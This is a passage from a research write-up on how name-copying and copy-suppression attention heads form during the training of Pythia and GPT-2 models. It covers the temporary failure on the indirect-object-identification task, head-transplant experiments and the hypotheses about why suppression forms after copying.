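The period also appears in other training runs and with other kinds of sentences. Nine other 160M models, which differ in random seed, data order or starting weights, averaged 27.7% at their low points. On 34 handwritten sentences with more varied wording, the three main models did even worse, at 3% to 15%.

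At the low point, the 160M model gives "John" a probability of about 2.4% and "Mary" about 1.2%, and some other token ranks first on almost 99% of prompts. These probabilities are far from the near-certainty in the overconfidence hypothesis, so the suppressing head had no extreme confidence to curb on this task. But the head didn't form on IOI prompts alone, and the model may have been far more confident on other text.

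### The heads that copy too early

To find the heads responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in turn. They kept the heads whose replacement raised the probability of "Mary" and increased its lead over both "John" and an unrelated third name, which were 21 of 144 heads in the 160M model, 17 of 384 in the 410M and 22 of 128 in the 1B. They then replaced the outputs of each model's whole group with averages from separate prompts in which no name repeats. On new names and sentences, this raised the logit difference by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38, respectively.

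These heads copy the name they read. The researchers kept the prompt the same but replaced what the heads read at the first "John" with what they would have read if another name were there. In the 160M model, this lowered the logit of "John" by 2.0 and raised that of the other name by 2.3.

A further check compared the 21 heads with 200 other groups of heads from the same layers that had similar attention and output. Replacing the 21 heads raised the logit difference by 1.09 on that set of prompts, while replacing any of the other groups raised it by at most 0.06. In a separately trained 160M model the gap was much smaller, with 0.319 against 0.316 for the best of the 200 groups. The evidence for a distinct group of copying heads is therefore strong in one model and marginal in the other.

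In all four models tested, two mentions of a name raised its score by less than the sum of what each mention added alone. The early preference for "John" therefore looks like plain copying from two mentions instead of one, with no extra boost for repetition.

Two of the 21 heads, L8H2 and L10H7, are Name Movers in the finished Pythia 160M, so some of the heads that promote "John" early in training end up promoting "Mary". The group as a whole also changes from harmful to helpful later on. Suppression therefore isn't the only thing that changes as the model recovers.

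### The head that later suppresses the name

To study suppression, Dahiya and Blondin took the suppressing head they had selected in each finished model and followed it back through earlier checkpoints. In the 160M model it is L8H9:

| Training step | Tokens seen (billions) | Attention to the second "John" | Direct push on "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
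| 2,000 (low point) | 4.2 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end) | 300 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head does almost nothing when the model is most wrong (its attention is 0.0088) and becomes active within the next thousand steps. In the 410M model, attention rises from 0.062 at the low point to 0.722 at step 3000, then settles at 0.336. The 1B model has only two measurements, 0.014 at the low point and 0.527 at the end.

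Testing copying and suppression with the same intervention gives the same order. In the separately trained 160M model, the copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1800, but a group of 15 suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6000.

In one experiment, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's weights at the low point with its final weights, left the rest of the early model unchanged, and ran it normally.

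| Model | Logit difference at the low point | With the finished head | At the end of training | Share of the gap closed | Share closed by eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 3.790 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| 410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 3.093 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| 1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 3.226 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

Transplanting the finished suppressor alone was enough to make each early model prefer the right name on average. Multiplying the original early head's output by 16 barely helped, moving the 160M model from −0.753 to −0.535, so the early head differs from the finished one in more than strength. In the 410M model, transplanting the suppressor together with eight heads that promote the right name closed 88.1% of the gap.

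The transplant shows that the early network already produces most of the signals the finished head needs, since the transplanted head reads the early model's activity. It doesn't show why those weights took so long to develop. Training minimizes loss on ordinary text, and IOI sentences are a tiny part of that text. Measuring this loss with the transplanted head in place would help explain the delay. If the loss fell, the head was already useful at step 2000 but training hadn't yet produced it; otherwise, suppression wasn't yet useful.

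### Is it copy suppression?

L8H9 may attend to the second "John" because earlier layers predict the name, as copy suppression requires, or only because the name is repeated. Dahiya and Blondin report many control experiments in their appendices, but none shows which explanation is correct.

The closest experiment replaced the output of the first MLP layer with its output on a prompt where the second "John" was a different name. In the finished 160M model, this reduced L8H9's attention to that position from 0.93 to 0.68, and it also fell in the other two models. The replacement changes which name is at that position and whether it is a repeat, and it can also change what the later layers predict, so any of the three could explain the fall. The direct path from the first MLP layer to the head carried none of the effect, so the signal must pass through components in between. These could be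 heads that predict "John" or heads that detect that the name has appeared before.

The transplant can't distinguish between these possibilities either. At the low point, the model scores "John" above "Mary", and the state at the second "John" also contains information that the name is repeated, so a head could be responding to either signal. A direct test would block L8H9 from reading the output of the earlier copying heads and check whether it still attends to the second "John".

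It is also unclear how much of L8H9's effect comes from directly lowering the score of "John". The head may change what other heads attend to, as four heads in GPT-2 Small do when they keep the Name Movers from attending to the repeated name. Two of the Name Movers in Pythia 160M and seven of the 21 early copying heads come after L8H9 and could use its output. The transplanted head may therefore have worked partly by reducing the early copying heads' attention to "John". Replacing only the direct path from L8H9 to the logits, as McDougall and colleagues did for L10H7, would show how much each route contributes.

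L8H9 also lowers the score of the wrong name, while L10H7 in GPT-2 Small lowers the score of the right one. L9H5 in Pythia 160M is more like L10H7, but nobody seems to have followed it through training. The suppressing head whose formation is best documented, L8H9, is therefore a different kind of head from L10H7, the best-documented copy suppression head.

### Why copying might come first

In these models, copying comes before suppression, as the naive copying hypothesis predicts. This is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because any head that forms to correct an error should form after the error appears. The overconfidence hypothesis would predict the same order if early copying made the model overconfident. Only the shared embedding hypothesis allows a different order, because it holds that the embedding itself causes copying from the start of training, so suppression could form before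 any head has learned to copy.

Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge that they haven't explained why suppression appears after copying. They suggest that suppression may become useful only once the model has a way to propose the repeated name, or that the order may come from the training data. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the training data or interfere with copying during training and see whether suppression changes.

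Their small training experiments give some support to the explanation based on training data. In one, a two-layer model saw three symbols at a time. The right answer was usually the last symbol, but in 2% to 10% of examples the last symbol repeated the first and the right answer was the middle one. In all ten runs, accuracy on these exceptions fell below chance at some point. A common rule and a rarer exception are therefore enough to produce the temporary failure, even without language data. The experiment doesn't show that a model needs a suppressing head to learn the exception.

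Frequency also mattered in a more realistic setting, where the researchers trained an eight-layer model on ordinary text mixed with IOI-like sentences. When these sentences made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, accuracy on new names dipped below chance and then recovered to about 90%. At 30%, accuracy did not dip, and without any such sentences the model never learned the task.

Two more eight-layer models, trained only on ordinary web text, learned the harmful copying but did not learn to correct it well. Their logit differences fell to about −0.26 before ending at +0.14 and −0.23. Ordinary text is evidently enough to teach a model to over-copy names, but these runs do not show what else a model needs to develop a suppressor.

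### Other evidence from checkpoints

Tigges and colleagues seem to have done the only other study that follows copy suppression heads through training. At each Pythia checkpoint, they scored the heads in the IOI circuit on how closely each behaved like a known type, then added up the scores for each type. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. Name Movers and copy suppression heads both appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, though the copy suppression heads did so at varying speeds and strengths. L8H9 became active between 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens, which fits this timing.

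These results can't show which kind of head formed first, because Pythia's checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart after step 1000, and both kinds could form, one after the other, between the same two checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues also note that a circuit found while the model still fails at the task generally means little, and that is the period when the order matters.

They also found that increasing model size didn't speed up learning much. Models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it at about the same pace as the 160M model. They suggest there may be a limit on how quickly the relevant heads can form. If so, when these heads form may depend more on how much text a model has seen than on how much room it has for specialized heads.

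Dahiya and Blondin found the same order in the two GPT-2 Small models from Stanford. At step 1500, both models preferred the wrong name. Replacing the head that would later suppress that name changed the logit difference by only about 0.002, compared with at least 1.5 by the end of training.

These two models have shared embeddings, so they could also have been used to test the third hypothesis, but the logit difference is the wrong measurement for it. At the last position of an IOI prompt, a head that cancels the copy of the current token would lower the score of "to". The difference between "Mary" and "John" would stay almost unchanged, so the head would look inactive even if it was cancelling the copy.

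### The tests that remain

The two checkpoint studies partly carry out the test that McDougall and colleagues proposed in 2023 for naive copying, but they cover only heads that help with IOI, and those heads haven't been shown to respond to predictions. Nobody seems to have run the other two tests. To test the overconfidence hypothesis, researchers would need to measure how confident the model's wrong predictions on ordinary text are when a negative head starts to form. To test the shared-embeddings hypothesis, they would need to record where the head attends in the first few thousand training steps.

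The Stanford GPT-2 models would suit both tests because they have saved checkpoints and shared embeddings. Choosing heads by how much they suppress copied tokens in ordinary text, instead of by how much they help with IOI, would also include heads like L10H7, which lower the score of the correct name.
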